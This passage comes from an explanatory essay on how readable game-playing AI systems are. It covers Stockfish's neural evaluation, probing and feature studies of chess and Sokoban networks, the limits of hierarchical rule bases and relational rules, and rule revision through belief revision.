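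Stockfish added its neural evaluation, called NNUE, in August 2020. *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes a network that takes basic inputs and has learned from the evaluations of millions of positions. Only parts of it need updating after a typical move, which makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. In the developers' first test, 60,000 quick games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, an advantage of 93 Elo points. In a second test of 40,000 games, with more time and processing power, the advantage was 89 points. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

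The developers did not drop the old evaluation at once, because it was faster. They kept it for positions where the outcome was fairly clear. The code that chose between the two in Stockfish 12 would make a neat little HKB:

- Usually, use the network.
- If one side is far ahead in material, use the hand-written evaluation.
- If one side is far ahead in material but the hand-written evaluation comes out nearly level, use the network.

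In July 2023, Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation. They explained in *Remove classical evaluation* that it made up roughly a quarter of the code and had not provided the ideas they had hoped for, either for new network inputs or for the search. In three tests of 100,000 games each, the engine lost only about two Elo points without it. This loss reflects only what the old evaluation still contributed in its last remaining role. On its own, it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the project's wiki page, *Syzygy tablebases*. The developers discussed strength and maintenance but not the loss of the readable table.

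Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-written evaluation, and a second, smaller network took over quickly evaluating easily decided positions. The developers removed that network too in Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, because it did badly in some positions. The current engine evaluates positions with one network, trained on hundreds of billions of positions, and the developers say the engine consistently finishes first in engine championships.

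Some of the old chess concepts have since returned as inputs to the network. Stockfish 18, from January 2026, gave the network direct information about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added information about pairs of pawns. Threats were also one of the 13 terms in the old table, where people set how many points each kind was worth. People still choose to include threats, but training now determines how the network uses the information. The two releases gained up to 46 and 44 Elo points over their predecessors, though each also included other improvements.

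### When rules won and when networks won

The rules outperformed the network in FreeCiv, where the network had fewer than 3,000 examples and the rule writers knew things those examples barely covered. In Go and chess, programs can generate almost unlimited training games, and networks far outperformed hand-written knowledge. The grid puzzles fall in between. A decision tree was already of some use after 100,000 moves, while the network that predicted Sokoban perfectly was trained on over ten times as many frames.

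Neural networks can also be given prior knowledge. Bamford and Lucas built into their network the knowledge that neighbouring cells matter most, and Stockfish's developers built into theirs the knowledge that threats matter. Giving the FreeCiv network the information that deserts are bad, or training it on more desert cities, might have erased the rules' lead. The choice between rules and a network depends partly on whether people know the actual values or only which things are relevant. If they know only what is relevant, a network can use that knowledge and learn the values.

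A designer may also want things other than strength. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a hand-tuned evaluation, so written chess knowledge was already good enough to beat any human before networks overtook it. At a gap of 250 Elo points, an engine with Stockfish's old evaluation would score about 19 per cent against the same engine with the network. That is far too low to win a championship between engines, but it may be acceptable to someone who wants to explain a position to a student.

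## How much of a game-playing neural network can be read, and are symbols any clearer?

When Stockfish's developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, terms such as king safety disappeared from the code. A network that plays chess well may have learned something similar, but researchers can't see this directly in its weights. They therefore study its *activations*, the numbers it computes while turning a position into an evaluation or a move. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change with every position, so researchers can look for patterns in them that correlate with a familiar concept.

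### What a probe can tell

The usual method is probing. Researchers collect many positions, work out whether a concept applies in each (for instance, whether White threatens mate), and record the activations in one layer of the network. They then train a small separate model, the probe, to predict the concept from the activations alone. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

ẑ = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The game-playing network itself doesn't change. If the concept applies in half of the positions, guessing gives an accuracy of 50 per cent.

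High probe accuracy does not by itself show that a network has learned a concept, because the information may come straight from the input. A probe can detect whether White has a queen from any layer that still holds a copy of the board. Researchers therefore train comparison probes on the input or on an untrained network. Even untrained networks often give remarkably high accuracies, as Pálsson (2024) points out in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis from Reykjavík University.

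A network may also carry information that it never uses. In the open grid, where the best move is always east, a network could pass the agent's row from layer to layer without the row affecting its choice of move. A probe would recover the row perfectly, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the agent uses it.

Low probe accuracy doesn't prove that a network lacks a concept either. Pálsson trained a network to compress chess positions and rebuild them. If the rebuilt position shows that White has a queen, the compressed version must have contained this fact, yet linear probes failed to detect the network's progress in storing it. A probe that was itself a small neural network did better. But a powerful probe may learn to compute the concept itself, in which case its success is weak evidence that the network represents the concept.

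To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and check whether its behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero and Stockfish

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its network. Their linear probes recovered many of these concepts more accurately from the network's activations than from its input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. They also probed the network throughout training. Material was at first the main predictor of the network's evaluations, and king safety and mobility became important only later.

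The probes usually recovered a concept only in part, and McGrath and colleagues stress that they measured correlation, not causation. They also used an algorithm to split the activations into factors without reference to human concepts. Pálsson reports that this produced 720 factors, and that the researchers could make sense of some but not many others, especially in the later layers.

In a thesis, Pálsson tested whether concepts that are easy to probe are also important to the network. For each concept, Pálsson compared a Stockfish network trained on ordinary data with one trained on data that lacked the concept. The two networks played each other, and the Elo points lost by the second measured the concept's importance. Importance had a correlation of 0.69 with a linear probe's accuracy and 0.73 with a neural probe's. The correlation was stronger, at 0.92, with the drop in a neural probe's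 accuracy from the first network to the second. The thesis plots only six concepts, so these figures are rough.

The thesis also compares Stockfish's network with the hand-written evaluation, which the program still contained at the time. A weighted sum of the hand-written terms explained about 50 per cent of the variation in the network's evaluations. The other half may still be readable, because a simple sum can't capture how the terms interact.

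The two evaluations differed sharply on king safety, which had less than a quarter as much influence on the network's result as on the hand-written one. Probes also detected it poorly in the network. However, two positions in the thesis suggest that the network does take the king's safety into account. In both, the hand-written evaluation favoured the attacker because of king safety, while the network correctly gave the defender a slight edge. The hand-written term is only one formula for king safety, and apparently not a very good one.

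### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Some of the most detailed readings of a game-playing network come from work on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned by trial and error, without a forward model. They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. When they drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

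To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to those at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns instead.

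| Layer | Agent's own route: probe patterns | Agent's own route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns, used as a control, redirected the agent in almost a third of cases in most of the tests, so the 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer is much weaker evidence than the 80.6 per cent in the third layer.

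These probes show what the plan is but not how the network makes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a network of the same design. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all of them and found that many need no probe. A high number in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when the box is on that square, which reads almost like a rule. They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan:

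1. It marks a few squares next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. It extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. If two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what the channels carried over from the previous step. Erasing this from the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing it from the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5 per cent. They also used their understanding to change the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. After they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level.

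The researchers call the work a partial reverse-engineering. They found no label for 21 of the 96 channels. Another 29 mix two or more directions, so their labels are only loose. The remaining 46, slightly less than half, have a specific meaning.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess networks are larger and harder to read. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network is a transformer, the type behind most language models, and processes the board as 64 separate squares. One version has about 109 million weights. Leela normally combines its network with MCTS, but the network also plays well without search, which raises the question of whether it computes future moves internally.

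In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used *activation patching* to test whether a chess-playing network looks ahead. They altered a puzzle slightly so that the winning move no longer worked. Then they ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations for one square with those from the altered version. If the network then gave the winning move a much lower probability, it had been using information stored at that square. One of the most important squares was the destination of the *third* move, which the player makes only after the opponent has replied.

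Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar effects for the fifth move and weaker ones for the seventh. In positions with two good continuations, disturbing the squares of one often made the network more likely to choose the other, as expected if it were considering both. Cruz can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the method may miss effects spread over many parts of the network.

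Finding a mechanism in a network doesn't guarantee that it decides the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, connected each of Leela's layers directly to the output stage to see which move the network would play if it stopped there. In some puzzles, a middle layer produced the winning move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, but the final layer produced a different one. The look-ahead still worked in these "forgotten" puzzles, as probes could recover the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved.

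Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play caused the forgetting, because most of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. They changed the activations in a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. They haven't worked out how the network implements the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

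In these puzzles, Leela's general preference for safety appears to override a specific calculation, the reverse of an HKB, where specific rules override general ones. A reader who had found only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move. An HKB can also contain bad rules, but its order of precedence is known in advance, while researchers had to discover Leela's by experiment.

### Splitting a network into features

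Probes find only concepts that someone thought to look for. Another approach is to train a stand-in for part of the network. The stand-in does roughly the same computation using many *features*, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then name each feature after examining when it is active. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, did this for all 15 layers of a Leela network. Each layer has two main parts, and the stand-in for each part has 16,384 features, for a total of about 490,000.

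Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently a sample of features responded to the same kind of situation. Features from one part of the layers scored 4.15 and those from the other 3.73, while the network's original units scored 2.05. Lin and colleagues also tested the features' names against board positions. Precision is how often the named condition holds when the feature is active, and recall is how often the feature is active when the condition holds. The feature for an enemy knight scored 100 per cent on both. One for checkmate threats by the enemy queen had a precision of 67 per cent and a recall of 10 per cent, so its name is at best a rough description.

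In the most interesting test, White's queen can give mate in one move by capturing on h7, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent. When the researchers silenced the feature that registers White's pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. Removing the pawn from the board had almost the same effect, which supports the name they had given the feature. They think the original probability was low because the network gave too much weight to defence, much as Sandmann and colleagues do for the forgotten puzzles.

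Most of this network remains unread. The paper lists 21 features with checked names as examples, and describes some features as hard to interpret. The stand-ins reproduce more than 60 per cent of the variation in the outputs they replace, so they may lose nearly 40 per cent in the worst layers. Nobody knows how much the missing part matters for the choice of move, so this figure is not the share of moves left unexplained.

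*Chessformer* (2026) applies a similar method to another chess network and finds many features for tactics such as forks and pins. It prints the first 20 features from each layer, out of 8,192 altogether. This is fairer than picking the clearest ones, but the features are named from the positions that activate them most strongly, and weaker activations may follow a different pattern.

A more basic problem is that a stand-in can predict a network's outputs without using the network's mechanism, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains. One remedy is to train the stand-in to react to small changes in the input as the original does. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) adds that without knowing the true features, one can't verify whether those found are genuine or a by-product of the method. Interventions on the original network, like the one with the pawn, reduce this doubt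 for the features they test.

People can also learn from a network without reading it in full. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to be new to human players. As Pálsson describes the method, they kept only concepts that helped another program after it was taught them. Four top grandmasters then studied example positions and became better at solving positions of the same kind. Four players is a very small group, and a player may learn to find such moves without being able to state a rule for them. The study also did not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could not learn.

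### Removing the names

All these readings depend on names that people attach to activations and then have to verify. Rules seem to avoid this work because their parts already have names. A reader can trace a decision to a rule, edit that rule and check each rule separately. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that this advantage is an illusion. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can make a pavement wet. The diagram looks clear, but its mathematics doesn't depend on the words, so the same structure could describe how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

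The computer scientist Drew McDermott gave a similar warning in his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. He complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and then too easily believed that the parts did what the names described. He recommended using a meaningless name like G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that the part understood anything.

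The two-rule base for the dungeon game can be put to this test:

| Dungeon | Meaningless names | Heating system |
|---|---|---|
| Usually, go. | Usually, G17. | Usually, heat. |
| If the door is shut and there is no key, search. | If S1 = b and S2 = d, then G04. | If the window is open and nobody is home, switch off. |

A computer would process all three versions the same way. A reader who sees only the middle column can't tell whether the rules guide an adventurer or control a boiler, let alone whether they are sensible.

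But the middle column is still easier to work with than a network. Given S1 = b and S2 = d, a reader can predict G04 and name the rule responsible. If each sensor has two values, there are four states, and changing G17 to another action alters the decision in three of them. All three tests of inspectability from the beginning therefore still work without meaningful names. When Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's activations, they could not list the affected decisions in advance. Only by running 10,000 ordinary puzzles could they find out that the changed network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

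Wentworth would probably reply that this misses the point, because for him interpretability means connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world. Others use the word differently. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which also questions whether simple models are more interpretable than deep networks, finds that people want interpretability for diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons. Rules, whatever their names, are very useful to someone who wants to know which decisions an edit will change, but the word "door" in a rule isn't enough to show whether the agent recognises a door.

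### Where symbols get their meaning

In a small game, the sensors supply the missing connection. The dungeon's designer wrote the code that sets S2 to one value when the agent has a key and to another when it doesn't. A reader of the middle column could work this out by picking up a key and watching S2.

A sensor's name can still be wrong. If the "key" sensor actually responded to any object the agent carries, an agent with only a torch would try to walk through a locked door when, according to the printed rules, it should search. A reader who trusted the name would look for the fault in the rules, but would have had to test the sensor first if it had been called only "S2". Even a correct name doesn't explain why a rule works, as the Camel Race rules about other camels showed.

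Size also affects readability. A reviewer of Wentworth's post agrees with its main point but finds the title too strong. A model that needs five unnamed numbers for a problem can reasonably be called more interpretable than one that needs 5,000, but models with a trillion or a quadrillion are both unreadable in practice. The reviewer expects that rule-like systems would also need billions of unnamed parts, inferred from data, to match human intelligence in general. Symbols can become unreadable at much smaller sizes, as the Sokoban lookup table showed.

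Some researchers therefore want to build in readable structure from the start. In program synthesis, a learner searches for a program in a language that people have designed, so the program's parts have a meaning before learning begins. For example, a program by Brenden Lake and colleagues for recognising handwritten characters composes each character from pen strokes. The approach works best where people already know the right parts, as they do for handwriting. An ambitious version would build a readable model of the whole world, but the learner would have to invent many of the parts itself, and people would have to find out afterwards what these stand for.

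Designers can also make neural networks easier to read. *Chessformer* handles each square of the board separately, so readers can see which square activates a feature. *Sparse Transformer* allows only a fixed number of units in certain layers to be active at a time, to make each unit specialise. Such designs help readers find where something happens and may separate functions that would otherwise be mixed, but researchers still need to test their interpretation of what each unit represents.

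A learned symbol in a rule base needs the same test. Suppose the dungeon agent sees only pictures, and a small network decides whether the door is shut. The two rules remain as readable as before. But if every shut door in the training pictures was brown, the symbol "shut" may mean "brown". An agent without a key would then start searching when it reached an open brown door, and the trace would be easy to read but would wrongly record that the door was shut.

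A researcher could measure the precision and recall of the symbol "shut" in new rooms, as Lin and colleagues did for Leela's features, and then paint an open door brown to see whether the symbol switches on. This is easy in a game, because the program records whether each door is open. With a camera in a real building, someone would first have to check the doors in person.

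## What can a rule hierarchy not express compactly?

The dungeon base is easy to work with, even with meaningless names, because it has only two rules. But an HKB needs dozens or hundreds of rules to express some ideas that fit into one sentence. This happens either because the world has no regularity that a default can capture, or because it has one that the rule format can't express.

### Counting premises

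A premise includes one of a sensor's values or leaves the sensor out, so a sensor with v values offers v + 1 choices. The number of possible premises is the product of these choices over all the sensors:

(v₁ + 1) · (v₂ + 1) · … · (vₙ + 1)

On the eight-by-six grid, this gives 9 · 7 = 63 premises: the empty one, 14 with a single value and 48 complete states. Five sensors with ten values each give 11⁵ = 161,051 premises. For an agent with six actions, the older extraction algorithm must then generate 966,306 candidate rules.

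Even with many premises, the finished knowledge base can be tiny, because the number of premises mainly affects how long learning takes. According to Apeldoorn, HKBs are compact only if the data's structure allows it.

### A door with ten levers

Suppose a game level has a door and ten levers. Pulling any lever opens the door if it is shut and shuts it if it is open. The door starts shut with all the levers up, so it is open whenever an odd number of levers are down. The agent can see the levers but not the door, so it has to act on the parity of the number of levers down, which is whether that number is odd or even. It should walk through the door if the number is odd and pull a lever if it is even.

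The obvious HKB has the default "pull a lever" and one complete exception for each state with an odd number of levers down. With n levers, half of the 2ⁿ states have an odd number down, so the HKB needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ exceptions.

| Levers | States | Rules, including the default |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 513 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 524,289 |

Shorter premises don't easily solve the problem, because a premise that omits any lever matches as many odd states as even ones. On its own, a rule about nine of the ten levers is therefore right only half the time. These figures don't prove that no shorter HKB exists, since rules on different levels might correct one another more efficiently. In this construction, though, the default eliminates only about half of a flat list, whereas the obstacle base reduced 17 recorded pairs to four rules. The agent also can't use what it learns about one combination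 of levers to predict the next.

A designer could add a sensor that reports whether the number is odd, and two rules would then be enough, but the designer would have to know in advance that parity matters. A neural network can represent parity with one hidden unit per lever, although the right weights are often hard to find by training.

Few games depend on parity, but many involve counting. In the Game of Life, a cell will be alive in the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, or if it is alive now and exactly two of them are. An HKB with the default "dead" would need 56 exceptions for the ways to choose three neighbours out of eight, and 28 for the ways to choose two. That makes 85 rules including the default, which is fewer than the 512 entries in a full table, but a reader would struggle to see from them that what matters is how many neighbours are alive, not which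 ones.

### One rule for every direction

An HKB premise can mention only particular values, so it cannot express "in the direction the fairy is moving". The scoring base for Butterflies therefore needs four rules to express that catching a butterfly earns points, one for each direction. For example, one rule covers a butterfly above the fairy and the action Up. The movement base needs eight rules for trees and hives.

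The repetition also slows down learning. If the agent has caught butterflies only above and to the left of the fairy, its scoring base will predict no points for the other two directions.

Comparisons between sensors cause the same trouble. "The monster is in my column" takes one rule per column, so eight on a grid with eight columns and a hundred on a grid with a hundred. Column numbers in an HKB are separate labels with no order, so even "column 5 or further right" takes three rules on the smaller grid, one each for x5, x6 and x7, unless the default covers those columns.

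### Cutting numbers into ranges

Continuous readings also have to become labels, each covering a range of values. Apeldoorn's clustering method chooses the ranges by dividing the readings into two groups, then three, and so on. It stops when it reaches a maximum set by the user, or when a group comes out empty, in which case it goes back to the previous result. InteKRator can add each range's centre and share of the data to its label, so a reader of the road-following rules can see that "far right" means a position of about 9.53.

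The method groups readings without considering the actions, so a boundary may not fall where the right action changes. For example, if an agent mostly records holes at distances of about two cells and about eight, two groups would put the boundary at five. If the agent has to jump at a distance of three, its rules can't distinguish a hole three cells away from one four cells away. More groups would help, but they would add values and possibly rules.

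Rules about ranges work especially poorly when the right action depends on how two readings compare. Suppose an agent should run for the exit if the exit is closer than the monster, and hide otherwise. On a chart with the two distances as its axes, the boundary between running and hiding is a diagonal line. Rules about ranges can divide the chart only parallel to the axes, so they approximate the diagonal with a staircase. A neural network can represent the line with two weights, one for each distance.

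Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, calculates what the staircase costs. If each of d sensors has B ranges, the share of wrong decisions shrinks in proportion to 1/B. But for a slanted boundary, the number of rules in an ordered list grows at least in proportion to

B^(d−1)

With two sensors, doubling the number of ranges roughly halves the error and doubles this minimum, but with four it multiplies the minimum by eight. Apart from ties, an HKB is an ordered list of this kind, so the result applies to it too.

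Garrido-Merchán also tested learned rule lists on control tasks with four to six numeric readings. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the rules did not earn more reward than decision trees in any of 15 runs. The rules' staircase-shaped boundaries can't fully explain this, because ordinary decision trees also split parallel to the axes.

### Choosing among hundreds of sensors

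Even the top-down extraction algorithm can become too slow when an agent has hundreds of sensors. With 100 sensors, a single state contains 4,950 possible premises with two values and 3,921,225 with four.

Apeldoorn addresses this by selecting the most relevant sensors before learning begins. For each pair of a sensor value and an action, the method multiplies how often the two occur together by how reliably the value predicts the action, then combines the results into one score per sensor. The user can choose how many sensors to keep, or let the program split them into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and drop the low-scoring group.

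This works well if each important sensor is informative by itself, but it fails in the room with the levers. Suppose the agent also has a sensor for the colour of the wallpaper, which takes two equally common values and is unrelated to the door. If all combinations of lever positions are equally common, every lever gets the same score as the wallpaper, because knowing the position of one lever leaves the chance of an open door at one half. If the selection drops even one lever, no rule about the others can predict whether the door is open better than chance.

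InteKRator can also save time by learning from a random sample of the record. The finished base may then be wrong about some of the recorded states, so the completeness guarantee no longer holds.

### Splitting one base into four

The GVGAI agent that learned Butterflies kept all its sensors but considered only one neighbouring cell at a time. Imagine a game with ten types of object, four orientations of the avatar and six actions. A single table covering the objects above, below, left and right of the avatar would have

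10⁴ · 4 · 6 = 240,000

entries for each possible outcome, such as "the score rises by 2". Four separate tables, one for each neighbouring cell, have

4 · (10 · 4 · 6) = 960

entries altogether. The agent extracts a small HKB from each table and then merges the four bases level by level. If two of them contain the same rule with different weights, the merged base keeps the lower weight.

Because of the splitting, no learned rule can depend on two neighbours at once. This does no harm in Butterflies, where only the cell the fairy is moving into matters. But suppose a butterfly earned no points while a hornet was on the opposite side of the fairy. The table for the cell above her would mix cases with and without a hornet below. If hornets were rare, the rule for catching a butterfly above her would predict two points even when a hornet was below her. In the Game of Life, splitting would be useless,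 since a single neighbour doesn't show how many of the others are alive.

One compromise would be a table for each pair of neighbouring cells. The six pairs would need 14,400 entries, far fewer than 240,000, and would be enough to learn about the hornet. The tables still could not express rules that depend on three or four neighbours.

### Rules with variables

Splitting makes the bases faster to learn, but a butterfly still takes four rules. A *relational* rule needs only one because it can contain variables. In the logic programming language Prolog, the rule might look like this:

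```
score_change(2) :- butterfly(D), move(D).
```

For any direction D, the score changes by 2 if a butterfly is in direction D and the avatar moves in that direction. Researchers have long used such clauses to describe games. In the Stanford Game Description Language, for example, clauses define a game's rules, legal moves and goals, as *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) explains.

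Relational rules can also work in levels of a different size from those they were derived from. Garrido-Merchán trained a neural network on DoorKey, a grid game in which the agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A program then turned the network's decisions into an ordered list of nine relational clauses, ending in a default. The clauses came from an 8 × 8 grid, but they scored 0.947 on 6 × 6 grids and 0.988 on 16 × 16 grids, close to the network's scores. Decision trees that used absolute cell coordinates matched the clauses on the original grid but scored zero on the other sizes.

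Garrido-Merchán attributes the difference to the relations, not to using a logic program instead of a tree. An HKB with the sensors "column" and "row" would probably fail on new grids, just as the trees did. One with sensors for neighbouring objects, like the GVGAI agent's, might do better, but it would still need a separate rule for each direction.

However, someone has to supply the relations. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract ASP rules from trained agents, but a person first defines predicates (named properties or relations, such as "next to") for the actions and the main features of the environment. If an important predicate is missing, the rules have to do without it or describe it in a roundabout way.

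Learning is also harder because there are many more possible rules. The usual method, inductive logic programming, looks for clauses that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Inductive general game playing* (2019) tested whether learning programs could work out a game's rules from records of play. This was difficult for the existing methods, partly because they lacked guidance about which kinds of rule to look for.

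Later results vary greatly, even between rules of the same game. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) timed the rule learner Popper on such tasks, with a one-hour limit, both without and with a preparatory step that reduces the number of rules to search.

| Game | What the learner had to predict | Popper | Popper after the preparatory step |
|---|---|---|---|
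| Fizzbuzz | The next count | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Fizzbuzz | The next success value | Limit reached | Limit reached |
| Firesheep | The next state of the sheep | Limit reached | 1,595 seconds |
| Free for All | The next capture | Limit reached | 346 seconds |
| Free for All | The next state of a cell | Limit reached | Limit reached |

Language models can guide the search, but they haven't made it faster. *ALBI* (2026) tested this on 30 standard tasks, nine of them about game rules. Popper solved every task, averaging 82 seconds and 6.8 attempts. Versions guided by three different language models also solved every task and needed only 1.4 to 1.7 attempts on average, but they took between 334 and 1,632 seconds. These versions had less human guidance, though, since Popper also received limits on things like the number of variables in a rule. All the examples were free of errors, which many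 records of play are unlikely to be.

The learned programs in these tests averaged fewer than three clauses, but a short relational rule can take more thought to read than a short HKB rule. Suppose a policy contains the rule "if there is a butterfly in direction D, go in direction D", and one butterfly is above the agent and another is to its left. In Garrido-Merchán's programs, the agent follows the first match that Prolog finds, so a reader has to know which direction Prolog tries first.

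Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the readability of such rules. Veronese and colleagues propose several measures that don't require human readers, including how well the rules for each action match the agent's behaviour and how much each feature contributes to its decisions. These measures can show whether a set of rules describes the agent well, but not whether a person will understand the rules.

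### Patterns around a move

Board games are also difficult for HKBs because each rule has to name one move. An arcade game may have only six actions, but a board game can have hundreds or thousands of possible moves. *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) instead describes patterns relative to a move. For example, one pattern might match any move that places a stone between two white stones, anywhere on the board.

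The program begins with patterns that have a single requirement, such as a white stone next to the destination. While it plays against itself, it combines existing patterns, or rotated and reflected versions of them, into larger ones. It also learns a weight for each pattern. To judge a move, it adds up the weights of all the patterns that match:

z(s, a) = sum of the weights of the patterns that match move a in state s

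The program is more likely to choose a move with a higher total. Deep learning typically uses millions of training games, whereas this approach can take as few as 100 or 200, though the programs it produces generally don't play at a superhuman level.

Each pattern is easy to picture, but its weight is hard to interpret because the patterns overlap. Suppose "next to a white stone" has a weight of 1.0 and "between two white stones" has a weight of −0.4. A move between two white stones matches both patterns, so it scores 0.6, which is higher than a move that matches neither. A reader who saw only the −0.4 might wrongly conclude that the program avoids such moves. In an HKB, the more specific rule would override the general one.

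Some overlaps between patterns come from the rules of the game. In chess, a pawn can move diagonally only when it captures a piece, so "diagonal pawn move" and "diagonal pawn move onto an enemy piece" always match the same moves. In Breakthrough, a piece may also move diagonally onto an empty square, so the two patterns can match different moves. Other overlaps come from the way the program plays. In noughts and crosses, the program nearly always opens in the centre, so in the games it learns from, some patterns match almost every reply and others match almost none.

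Checking redundant patterns also leaves less time for search. To reduce their number, Soemers and colleagues distilled the learned policies for 43 board games into decision trees. The trees evaluate one move at a time, so they don't need a separate outcome for every move on the board.

### Programs

A general programming language can express all the examples above in a few lines. For the door, one line is enough:

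```
door_open = (levers_down % 2 == 1)
```

The expression `levers_down % 2` gives the remainder after division by two, so the line works for any number of levers. A program can also count living neighbours, compare two distances or record that the agent has picked up a key.

This freedom makes programs harder to learn, because there is no fixed list of candidates like the 63 premises of the grid. It can also make them harder to read. A reader may have to work through many repetitions of a loop to find the result, unlike in an HKB, and no method can determine for every program whether it will stop.

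Designers can avoid the worst of this by restricting the kinds of program allowed. Garrido-Merchán's Prolog programs are ordered lists of clauses with a default at the end, so they always return an action. They are also easy to edit automatically. In a game with two rooms, a key and a door, a search procedure tried changes to the clauses and kept only those that increased the expected reward. The edited program played perfectly in every run, and it beat the original network in all 15 runs where the network had trained only briefly.

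The procedure could calculate the exact effect of every edit because the game has only 16,944 reachable states. In a much larger game, it would have to estimate the effect from sample games, and an edit that improved play in the sample could still worsen it in other games.

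## How is a knowledge base kept correct when the game changes?

A knowledge base that is correct in the training levels can be wrong in the next one, where a butterfly may be worth a different number of points or a new kind of object may appear. The GVGAI agent that learned Butterflies therefore corrects its rules while it plays. It uses belief revision, which means changing a knowledge base as little as possible to fit new information.

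Revision can be much faster than relearning from statistics. Suppose the agent's record contains 100 cases in which a butterfly earned two points. If butterflies are now worth three, the agent needs 101 new cases before three points becomes the more frequent result, but a revision algorithm can correct the prediction after the first one.

### Revising a single prediction

Apeldoorn presents the revision algorithm for forward models, in which each rule predicts a result that the agent can check one tick later. After every move, the algorithm works as follows:

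1. Ask the knowledge base what it predicts for the previous state and the chosen action. If the prediction matches what happened, stop.
2. If the wrong prediction came from a rule above the lowest level, add a new rule to the lowest level. Its premise is the exact state and action, and its conclusion is the observed result.
3. If the wrong prediction came from a rule on the lowest level, remove that rule and ask again. If the prediction is now correct, stop.
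4. If it is still wrong, add a rule with the observed result to the lowest level, as in step 2.

The algorithm searches the base at most twice, so it is quick enough to run between moves.

In one of Apeldoorn's examples, the fairy reaches a harder level where a butterfly earns only one point. When she moves up onto a butterfly, the base predicts two points, so the algorithm adds an exception for this state that predicts one. A still harder level introduces hornets, which subtract a point. The base has no rule about hornets, so the default predicts no change in score, and the algorithm adds a second exception. If the fairy then returns to a level where butterflies earn two points, the first exception is wrong. The algorithm only has to remove it, because the general rule is still in the base. The hornet exception stays. If butterflies were now worth three points, step 4 would replace the old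 exception with a new one.

Step 3 helps to keep outdated exceptions from piling up, but it only works in states that the agent visits again.

A policy is harder to revise in this way. If an agent goes right and falls into a hole ten moves later, the fall doesn't show which action was the mistake or what the agent should have done instead. InteKRator's revision function can also change a policy, but a person or another program has to supply the correct action.

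### Does the algorithm revise rationally?

Logicians have standard conditions for rational belief change, called the AGM postulates after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose joint paper appeared in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. Their three-author model is still at the core of the field, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006).

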